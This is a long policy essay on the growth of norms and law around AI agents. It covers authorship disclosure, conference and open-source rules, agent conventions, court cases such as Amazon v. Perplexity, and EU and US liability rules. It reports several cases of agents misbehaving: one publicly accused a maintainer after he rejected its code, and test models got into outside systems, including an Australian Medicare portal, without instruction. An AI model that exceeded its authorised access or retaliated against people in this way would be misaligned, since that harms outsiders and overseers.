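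Centola and colleagues caution that the 25% figure is not universal. Nobody in the experiment was attached to the old name, and the payments strongly favoured matching. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports that real-life estimates range from 0.3% to 40% of a population.

A naming convention is also self-enforcing, because anyone who departs from it loses money immediately. But a researcher may gain by keeping quiet about using AI, so a norm of disclosure holds only if other people notice and object, as Americans did after campaigners taught them to mock jaywalkers.

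### Disclosure in mathematics

Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, counted acknowledgments in *preprints*, papers that authors post online before peer review. The share was 4% in April and 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution. The mathematician Hendrik De Bie then opened every new preprint in two fields from September 14 to 18. As De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, reports, 53 of the 152 papers acknowledged using AI for the mathematics itself, and eight for other purposes such as language, which makes 40% in all. By late November the share across mathematics was about half, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

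These figures combine two quantities:

share disclosing = share using AI × share of users who disclose it

If 8% of authors used AI in April and 50% in August, and half of those users disclosed it in both months, the share disclosing would have risen from 4% to 25% without any change in the norm. AI use certainly grew over those months, so the rise in disclosure overstates how much the norm strengthened.

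A better test is whether authors who have not used AI say so. Of the 91 papers in De Bie's sample that did not acknowledge AI, only six stated that the authors had not used it. In September, then, few mathematicians felt that every paper needed a statement about AI use.

De Bie tried to strengthen the norm by emailing all the papers' authors, about 300 people, to ask for an AI statement or thank them for including one. In the 33 replies, several authors promised to add a statement, but some refused to name the model they had used. Publishers are now making these statements a requirement. Springer told the editors of one journal that it would make them compulsory for new submissions by the end of 2026. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) calls for all journals and conferences to require detailed statements.

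### Rules that authors ignore

Medical journals have had such a requirement for years, with little visible effect. The blog Awesome Capital (2026) summarises two research letters on the subject.

| Journals | Period | Manuscripts | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA Network | August 2023 to October 2025 | More than 105,000 | 3.3% |
| BMJ | April to November 2024 | More than 25,000 | 5.7% |

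Disclosure is even rarer in published papers. Researchers at Peking University found that 70% of journals had clear rules on AI writing tools, but only 76 of some 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed using them, or about one in 40 of the papers suspected of containing AI text, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026). In what appears to be the same project, described by The Scientist, suspected AI text was about equally common in journals with and without a policy. The detection method could not distinguish papers written by AI from those only polished by it, so some of the suspected authors may have had little to disclose.

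Caparelli Piochi's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* cites a survey of 416 researchers in which 37% had used AI for manuscripts but only 14% had disclosed it.

Fear of stigma is a plausible reason for not disclosing AI use. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people had less trust in someone who admitted using AI for a task, and even less if somebody else exposed it. Admitting AI use therefore preserves more trust than hiding it only if exposure is likely, and journals seldom check.

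Mathematicians may disclose more because using a powerful model now carries less shame in their field and because colleagues read their preprints within days. The comparison with medicine is rough, since the medical figures date from when AI was much weaker. Biology is a closer comparison, and Abrishami reports in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using language models.

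A disclosure norm can also be unfair. Baronchelli worried in 2023 that it would penalise researchers who use AI to correct their English. Suspected AI text was more common in papers from countries where English is not the main language.

### Who gets the credit

On June 2, 2026, mathematicians published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. It ties credit for a result to specific authors who also take responsibility for its correctness. Among other things, it advises researchers to disclose the tools they use and affirm "the humanity of authorship", according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*.

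The AI companies have not accepted this. According to Quanta, OpenAI signs mathematics papers as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading publisher of computer science, requires every author to be an identifiable human being and prohibits collective authorship, according to the policy quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. Publishers seemed to have settled the question of AI authors in early 2023, when models could not yet prove important theorems.

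Even people who agree that authors must be human disagree about particular cases. In a post on Computational Complexity (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines writing a paper by email with a student who turns out to have been pasting the messages into ChatGPT. Fortnow thinks the student should come off the author list, but that it would feel strange to publish the paper as the work of one person.

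Mathematicians have enforced their norms by public disapproval, with mixed results. In August 2026, students at the California Institute of Technology announced a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems. Anthropic and OpenAI each promised $1 million. An open letter against the event drew about 2,000 signatures, but about 2,000 people applied to take part or judge. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that two well-known mathematicians brought the sides together, and that by late September they had agreed on a new format. Teams would look for better proofs of old results, and some would spend two months revising their work with mentors. Neither AI company was a sponsor by the time of the agreement.

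Disapproval had less effect on OpenAI. On September 29, after more than 600 mathematicians had replied to a survey, an advisory group published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). It asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers cannot use, and to release any significant results responsibly. OpenAI released a collection of manuscripts on October 6. The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics accused the company of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research" in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). OpenAI could claim to have followed the advice on release while ignoring the request to stop testing. It needs the goodwill of mathematicians much less than the students did, who depended on it for their event and their careers.

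### A conference that tests understanding

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) changed its rules within one yearly cycle. Its 99-member programme committee feared receiving many papers that their own authors did not understand, and voted for new policies that it calls experiments. For the 2027 conference, each author may appear on at most five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and authors and reviewers may use AI.

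STOC's call for papers requires authors to disclose substantive AI use but exempts light editing of their own text, which addresses Baronchelli's worry about language. Because disclosure is hard to check, the committee also requires authors to explain their work in a 20- to 30-minute video, which reviewers can judge for themselves. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Authors who used AI heavily can still pass if they understand the proof, but passing will be harder if they merely copied it.

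Submissions to STOC rose despite the new rules. The conference lists 1,665, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years, and more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had expected. Submissions also rose by 50% at one other conference and 66% at another, so it is impossible to say how many STOC would have received without the limit. The videos may still improve the papers STOC accepts.

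### Agents that write, call and buy

Volunteers who maintain open-source software, which anyone can read and modify, face a similar flood. Like conference committees, they can refuse a contribution, but each project decides for itself. In April 2024, Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned contributions made with AI tools. In October 2025, another version, Fedora, allowed them if the contributor took responsibility and disclosed significant AI use. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports after AI-generated reports of nonexistent flaws overwhelmed them. After two years, many projects had rules, but there was no common one.

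These rules assume a contributor who cares about being refused. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer for the charting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping. People would condemn a human contributor for this, but it was unclear whom to condemn here because the agent's operator was anonymous.

In May 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phoned businesses in a human-sounding voice. Critics objected that the people answering could not tell they were talking to a machine, and within days Google said the system would identify itself. One company controlled the product, and almost everyone saw the problem. There is no such agreement about shopping agents. Amazon argues that an agent buying from its site should identify itself, while Perplexity argues that its agent doesn't have to because it acts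 with the user's permission.

### What the public accepts

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text, and 73% were willing to let AI help at least a little with daily tasks. The questions were about AI in general, so the answers do not measure what people will tolerate from an agent that spends their money or answers their email.

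People's conduct can differ sharply from their stated opinions. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, people earned more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the report to a machine and could only set it a general goal between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were honest. The participants knew that lying was wrong, but delegation let them profit from a lie without telling it themselves. Users might similarly accept conduct from their agents that they would be ashamed of in themselves, in which case a norm against it would form slowly among users.

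People do not yet agree on whom to blame. In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, participants judged descriptions of crashes in which a human driver and an automated system shared control and both made mistakes. They blamed the human more, which fits the "liability sponge" that Elish and Hwang described in aviation. People disagree even more about software agents, as the competing explanations of the PocketOS deletion showed.

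General norms about agents will probably take years to form, even though mathematicians formed theirs in months. Mathematicians read their colleagues' papers and depend on their good opinion, whereas a shopkeeper may never learn that an agent placed an order, and so cannot approve of it or resent it. Americans took about 35 years to change their ideas about who belonged in the streets, although everyone could see the cars. Agents may spread faster than cars did, which would give people more experience of them sooner, but much of what agents do is out of sight.

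### Conventions among agents

Agents that interact with one another can agree much faster than people. Ashery and colleagues ran the naming game with groups of 24 agents, each group running on a single language model. In each round, an agent chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if it matched its partner's choice and losing 50 if it didn't. Agents could see their last five encounters, but their instructions did not mention a group. With three of the four models tested, groups agreed on one letter by about round 15. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

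Groups of agents tended to favor one letter even when single agents had no preference. Given a choice between Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, at first chose each about half the time. By their third encounter, 56% chose M, because they responded differently to equivalent histories of success and failure. Groups then tended to settle on M. A developer who tested one agent at a time would have missed this bias.

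The minority needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. A convention among agents could be very stable or very easy for an attacker to change, and the 25% found among people can't be assumed to apply. But the choice of a letter has no moral significance, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and outside the experiment, agents based on different models will deal with one another. The experiment is good evidence that agents can form conventions nobody designed, but it does not show which ones shopping or trading agents will adopt.

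Agents might also weaken the norms people already have. Edelman and colleagues argue that "norm-blind agents" will weaken the informal understandings that social order depends on. One of their examples is an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed, because it applies the rule regardless of its purpose. They offer no measurements, but Centola's experiment suggests how this could happen. An agent that never follows a norm resembles a confederate who always uses the other name, and once people meet enough such agents, they may stop expecting anyone to comply. The history of robots.txt is consistent with this, since some site owners have given up on asking bots to stay out and now block them.

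Designers can avoid this damage by building agents that follow social norms. Edelman and colleagues propose training agents to infer norms from group behaviour that individual desires do not explain. A default setting can be enough for simpler norms. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code has added a line naming Claude as co-author to the changes it saves, so many programmers have disclosed their use of AI without deciding to. But a company can quickly remove such a default.

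## What courts and governments have done about AI agents so far

Courts and governments have dealt with AI agents mostly under laws that predate them. This section measures response times from October 2024, when Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer by reading the screen, moving the cursor and typing. March 2023 would also be a defensible start date, because that is when a programmer published AutoGPT, a free program that let a language model plan and carry out a chain of steps. AutoGPT often got stuck, so few people used it for real work. Starting in March 2023 would add 19 months to every response time.

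By this count, agents had been in public use for a little over two years by early December 2026. Of the four leading court cases, only *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an agent that acts for its user. The others concern a chatbot, a program that screens job applicants, and search summaries. Judges may later apply the rulings in those three cases to agents, much as earlier judges applied cases about frightened horses to cars.

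| Case | Question | Older law applied | Time taken | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Does an airline answer for its chatbot's mistake? | Negligent misrepresentation | 15 months from the mistake to the ruling | Nothing between the parties |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Can applicants sue the maker of screening software? | Laws against job discrimination | 17 months from the suit to a ruling that they can | Whether the software discriminated |
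| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Does a company break into a shop's computers when its agent shops there? | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | 9 months from the suit to the appeal ruling | Contract and tort claims |
| German ruling on Google | Are AI summaries Google's own statements? | Liability for one's own statements | About 15 months from the summaries' launch in Germany | Whether the ruling holds |

### Companies that speak through software

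In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website contradicted this, and Air Canada refused to pay. Moffatt filed a claim with British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

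The tribunal applied the law of negligent misrepresentation, which makes a business liable for a careless false statement that a customer reasonably relies on. Air Canada denied liability for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the idea. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

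Air Canada accepted the decision, which does not bind other courts. The security expert Bruce Schneier still sees the decision as a potential precedent. His *AI and Liability* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as a company must honour a contract that an employee signs in its name. The Air Canada case was quick partly because it was small. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and did not need a lawyer, and nobody had to explain why the software had made the mistake.

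In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the content of the AI-written summaries that its search engine shows above its list of links. Google had argued that users could check the facts themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

In the United States, Section 230 probably would not protect a search summary, because it consists of new sentences, while an ordinary search result points to a page that somebody else wrote. The German ruling has no force there, but an American judge could reach the same result by similar reasoning.

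Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of Google's summaries contained mistakes. At five trillion searches a year, that would mean about 16,000 faulty summaries a second if every search produced a summary. Most of the mistakes are harmless, but one summary falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and his lawsuit in Ontario was still under way in June. Schneier welcomes the pressure on companies to make fewer mistakes.

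Schneier also mentions a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build agents that shop for people, and asks whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the customer did not want. Neither ruling settles that question. Moffatt relied on a false statement, whereas the owner of a shopping agent may receive only accurate information and still end up with the wrong product.

### Software that screens job applicants

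Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers that used its software repeatedly turned him down. He claimed that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Because Workday was not his prospective employer, Judge Rita Lin first had to decide whether he could sue it.

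American laws against job discrimination cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed discrimination claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that it was such an agent, because employers had handed it part of the work of choosing whom to reject. Under this theory, the agent is Workday itself, and the software is only the tool it used.

Mobley also does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. If a program passes 30 of every 100 applicants under 40 but only 15 of every 100 equally qualified applicants over 40, the gap can be unlawful unless the defendant can justify the method. Rules like this suit software better than the ban on spoofing, which depends on intent.

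The case has moved slowly since. In May 2025 Lin let other applicants over 40 join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 joined. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 she again refused to dismiss claims against Workday. On November 10 the company asked her to break up the group and to reject wider claims that could cover millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it is a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. It also argues that the features in dispute came from two different companies and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on.

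Judge Lin will hear Workday's request on March 9, 2027, four years after the suit began (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). If she grants it, 15,000 people would have to sue one by one, and few lawyers would take a single rejected application to trial. The court took 17 months to decide who could be sued, and it has not yet ruled on whether the software treated older applicants unfairly.

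### A shopping agent in Amazon's store

In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an agent, called the Assistant, that can shop for users. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's agents were not welcome in its store, and it repeated this afterwards. Browsers normally send websites a line of text that identifies them, but Perplexity chose not to use this line to disclose that an agent was at work, so Amazon could not easily block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, first passed in 1984, and a similar California law.

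On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems while the case continued, and to destroy the data they had collected there. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on a 2016 precedent about Power Ventures, a company that had its users' permission to send messages through Facebook but kept doing so after Facebook told it to stop. Chesney likewise found that Amazon's customers had let Perplexity's assistant into their accounts without Amazon's authorization.

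Perplexity appealed the next day, and the order never took full effect. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on August 4 in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). No other federal appeals court had yet applied the hacking law to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

The appeals court's answer depends on how the Assistant works:

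1. The user's browser, running on the user's own computer, loads a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers reply with instructions, such as which button to press.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the user's browser, which contacts Amazon again.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges held that the Assistant is a tool, not a person, so it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, with the tool's help. Amazon had argued that the Assistant acts on its own and takes its directions from Perplexity, so its actions are Perplexity's. The judges noted that the court in the Power Ventures case had simply assumed that the company gained access.

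The act is mainly a criminal law, and courts resolve real doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favour, which helped Perplexity. It also helped that Amazon's reading of the act could have made its own customers criminals for helping Perplexity get access. The court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak too. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. Its expert listed security risks, but only one of his examples involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

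The judges stressed that their decision was narrow. They did not rule on tort claims, or on a case in which Perplexity controlled the Assistant more closely. Some agents run in a browser on the AI company's servers, so the company's computers contact the shop directly. The ruling may therefore depend on where the browser runs, which hardly matters to the shop or the customer.

Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026), but the court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case went back to the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint that Amazon filed on September 21. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted,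 which could matter because the judges limited their ruling to the evidence before them. The complaint also relies on contract law. The appeals court had pointed out that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. LinkedIn also used contract law against hiQ, losing on the hacking law but winning on its user agreement.

Amazon was by then using its terms against a second agent, Meta's Muse. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaching conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. A shop can apply contract terms to agents quickly because it can write them in a day, but it is the customer who agreed to them. Together, the appeals ruling and Amazon's terms leave the person who sent an agent most exposed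 to blame for its visit.

The appeal ruling came nine months after the complaint, while leading cases on threshing machines, cars and power tools were decided four to six years after the harm. Amazon's case moved faster because it sought an order to stop the conduct, which a party can appeal before trial, and because the court agreed to hurry. People seeking compensation for past harm usually cannot appeal that early.

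### Agents in other organisations' systems

In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got onto the open internet and into other organisations' systems without being told to. Stan described the cases on August 3. One case that OpenAI disclosed later began on June 18, when a model reached four Australian government systems, including Services Australia's portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives most of the dates.

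| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The model enters the systems | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing earlier tests | About 58 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 84 |
| September 11 | Staff read the email | 85 |
| September 15 | Services Australia tells the national cybersecurity agency | 89 |
| September 22 | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |
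| September 24 | The government's account is public | 98 |

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model opened files that were not public. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had accessed any individual's records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The acting prime minister said that Sam Altman did not mention the incident when they met earlier in September.

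OpenAI did not know what its model had done until more than two-thirds of the 84 days had passed. It then waited almost four weeks because it wanted to finish its investigation first, and has since said that it should have shared its early findings. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that officials' emails and texts revealed delays on the Australian side too. Between 2018 and 2025, Services Australia reported 165 of its own data breaches to the privacy regulator. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, it took 50 days or more after learning of the breach in 71% of cases, which is longer than OpenAI took after discovery.

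Breach notification laws would not have helped much, because they put the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data, and Services Australia did not know about the intrusion. A rule for agents would have to require the company whose agent gained access to report it by a deadline that runs from discovery. Only closer monitoring of tests could shorten the 58 days before discovery.

The Australian government began investigating whether the access had broken the law, and by November it was planning stricter AI rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain the models they test. Officials began asking questions within weeks of disclosure, but months after the events.

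It is much harder to say who must pay than it was in Moffatt's case. Suppose a test agent gets into a small accounting firm's computers, copies some files and leaves. The firm spends $40,000 on investigators, who find no damage.

- The hacking law requires intent, and nobody at the AI company intended the visit. The *Amazon* reasoning does simplify one point, since a company that tests its own agent is both its maker and its user and cannot point to a customer.
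- A negligence claim needs no intent, but the firm must show that the company was careless in containing its agent, and the company holds nearly all the evidence.
- The economic loss rule may defeat the claim anyway, because the firm lost only money.
- No contract connects the two businesses.

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents will harm outsiders. Early aviation statutes addressed the same problem by making aircraft owners strictly liable to people on the ground. No court has yet had to choose between negligence and strict liability for AI agents. The victims of the 2026 incidents were governments and technology companies, which can absorb the cost and may prefer an apology and better safeguards to a lawsuit.

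### Rules against blaming the software

Some governments have barred the defence that an AI acted alone. California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. A developer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that the victim shared the fault. The accounting firm would therefore not face the autonomy defence, but it would still have to prove carelessness.

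Connecticut followed on October 1, 2026, with a narrower law that bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Mills calls it the strictest state provision on employers' liability so far. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission likewise holds that agents are not independent actors. That would leave companies answerable for their agents under the existing ban on unfair or deceptive practices. However, the chairman's position is not a binding rule, and a successor can abandon it.

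These measures confirm what courts were already doing, as Air Canada's argument had failed two years before California banned it. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which expects courts to ask whether the company or person deploying an agent authorised its conduct. The firm adds that businesses can divide the risk by contract, but that these contracts do not bind consumers or regulators. It expects the harder disputes to involve chains of agents supplied by different companies.

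New York City's Local Law 144 shows how little a rule can achieve without effective enforcement. The law requires employers to have hiring software audited for bias every year, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. The city began enforcing it in July 2023, but in December 2025 state auditors found the enforcement ineffective.

### Europe's revised liability rules

The European Union has gone further than any American state in changing who pays for harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Lawyers argued for decades over whether the old directive, from 1985, covered software. The new one defines software, including AI systems, as a product, however the maker supplies it.

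Liability under the directive is strict, but an injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts can order the maker to hand over evidence. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, a judge can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. These rules address the problem the accounting firm would face in suing a company that holds all the records.

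The firm still could not use it. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used professionally. A family whose agent deleted its photographs could recover the cost of restoring them, but PocketOS could not claim for its data because it is a company and the data belonged to its business. The bakery could not recover the price of the wrong flour either, because a purely financial loss does not count. A model that escapes during a test is also likely to fall outside the directive, because its maker has not yet put it on the market.

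The European Commission proposed the directive in September 2022, and legislators adopted it in October 2024. Member states then had about two years to write it into national law, for a total of a little over four years. A companion proposal would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw that proposal for lack of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on carelessness.

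### The AI Act and its delays

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before language models could operate computers, and the Act came into force in August 2024.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Commission's powers to evaluate those models, restrict them and fine their makers |
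| August 2026, as first planned | Main duties for high-risk systems, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone to as late as December 2027 |

The EU AI Act assigns duties to those who make and use AI systems, however autonomous the systems are, so its drafters did not need to foresee agents to cover them. But its main duties depend on whether a system's purpose is high-risk, such as hiring, and a general agent may have no fixed purpose.

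On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents got into other people's systems. The investigations would be the first test of enforcement powers that were then four months old. Companies that break the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), that the Act's research exemption covers the testing of unreleased models. If they are right, the Act would apply to an agent only from its release, and these incidents happened before then.

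### Three proposals in Congress

No US federal statute specifically addresses AI agents, apart from the short provisions on electronic agents in the E-SIGN Act of 2000. The White House Accord of September 2026 has no legal penalties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three major proposals on the most advanced AI that members of Congress had made by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

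| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval required before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways; power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

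Only the SAFE AI Act would answer the accounting firm's question, by making the developer liable for what its model did to a stranger.

If Congress passed a SAFE AI Act on the first day of its new session in January 2027, the act's 18-month delay means it would mostly take effect in July 2028, three years and nine months after October 2024. Even that is optimistic, because proposals lapse when a Congress ends and sponsors would have to reintroduce them in January. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump could still refuse to sign.

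### The measures of time

If California's AB 316 counts as the first binding rule for AI agents, it came 14 months after the start date. In the United States, the first binding rule took six years for cars, eight for aircraft and five for the web. The comparison overstates California's speed, though, because AB 316 covers every kind of AI and creates no new duties. If only a rule written for agents counts, American law had one 25 years before the start date, in the statutes on electronic agents, and has added little since. Europe's AI Act also came before the start date, by two months, much as Britain's Red Flag Act came before the car.

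The law has barely begun to spread between states. Nine months after California's law took effect, Connecticut applied a similar idea to employers only, and adoption by the median state is a long way off. Data breach laws took four years to reach that point. The time to settle is at least two years so far, since a general rule would have to cover strangers and the only American proposal to do that is a draft.

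It is too early to say whether conduct has changed. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Its agents may have behaved better since June, or the company may take several months to find and report such cases, as it did in Australia. It would help to tell these explanations apart if OpenAI published how many tests it ran each month and when it discovered each incident.
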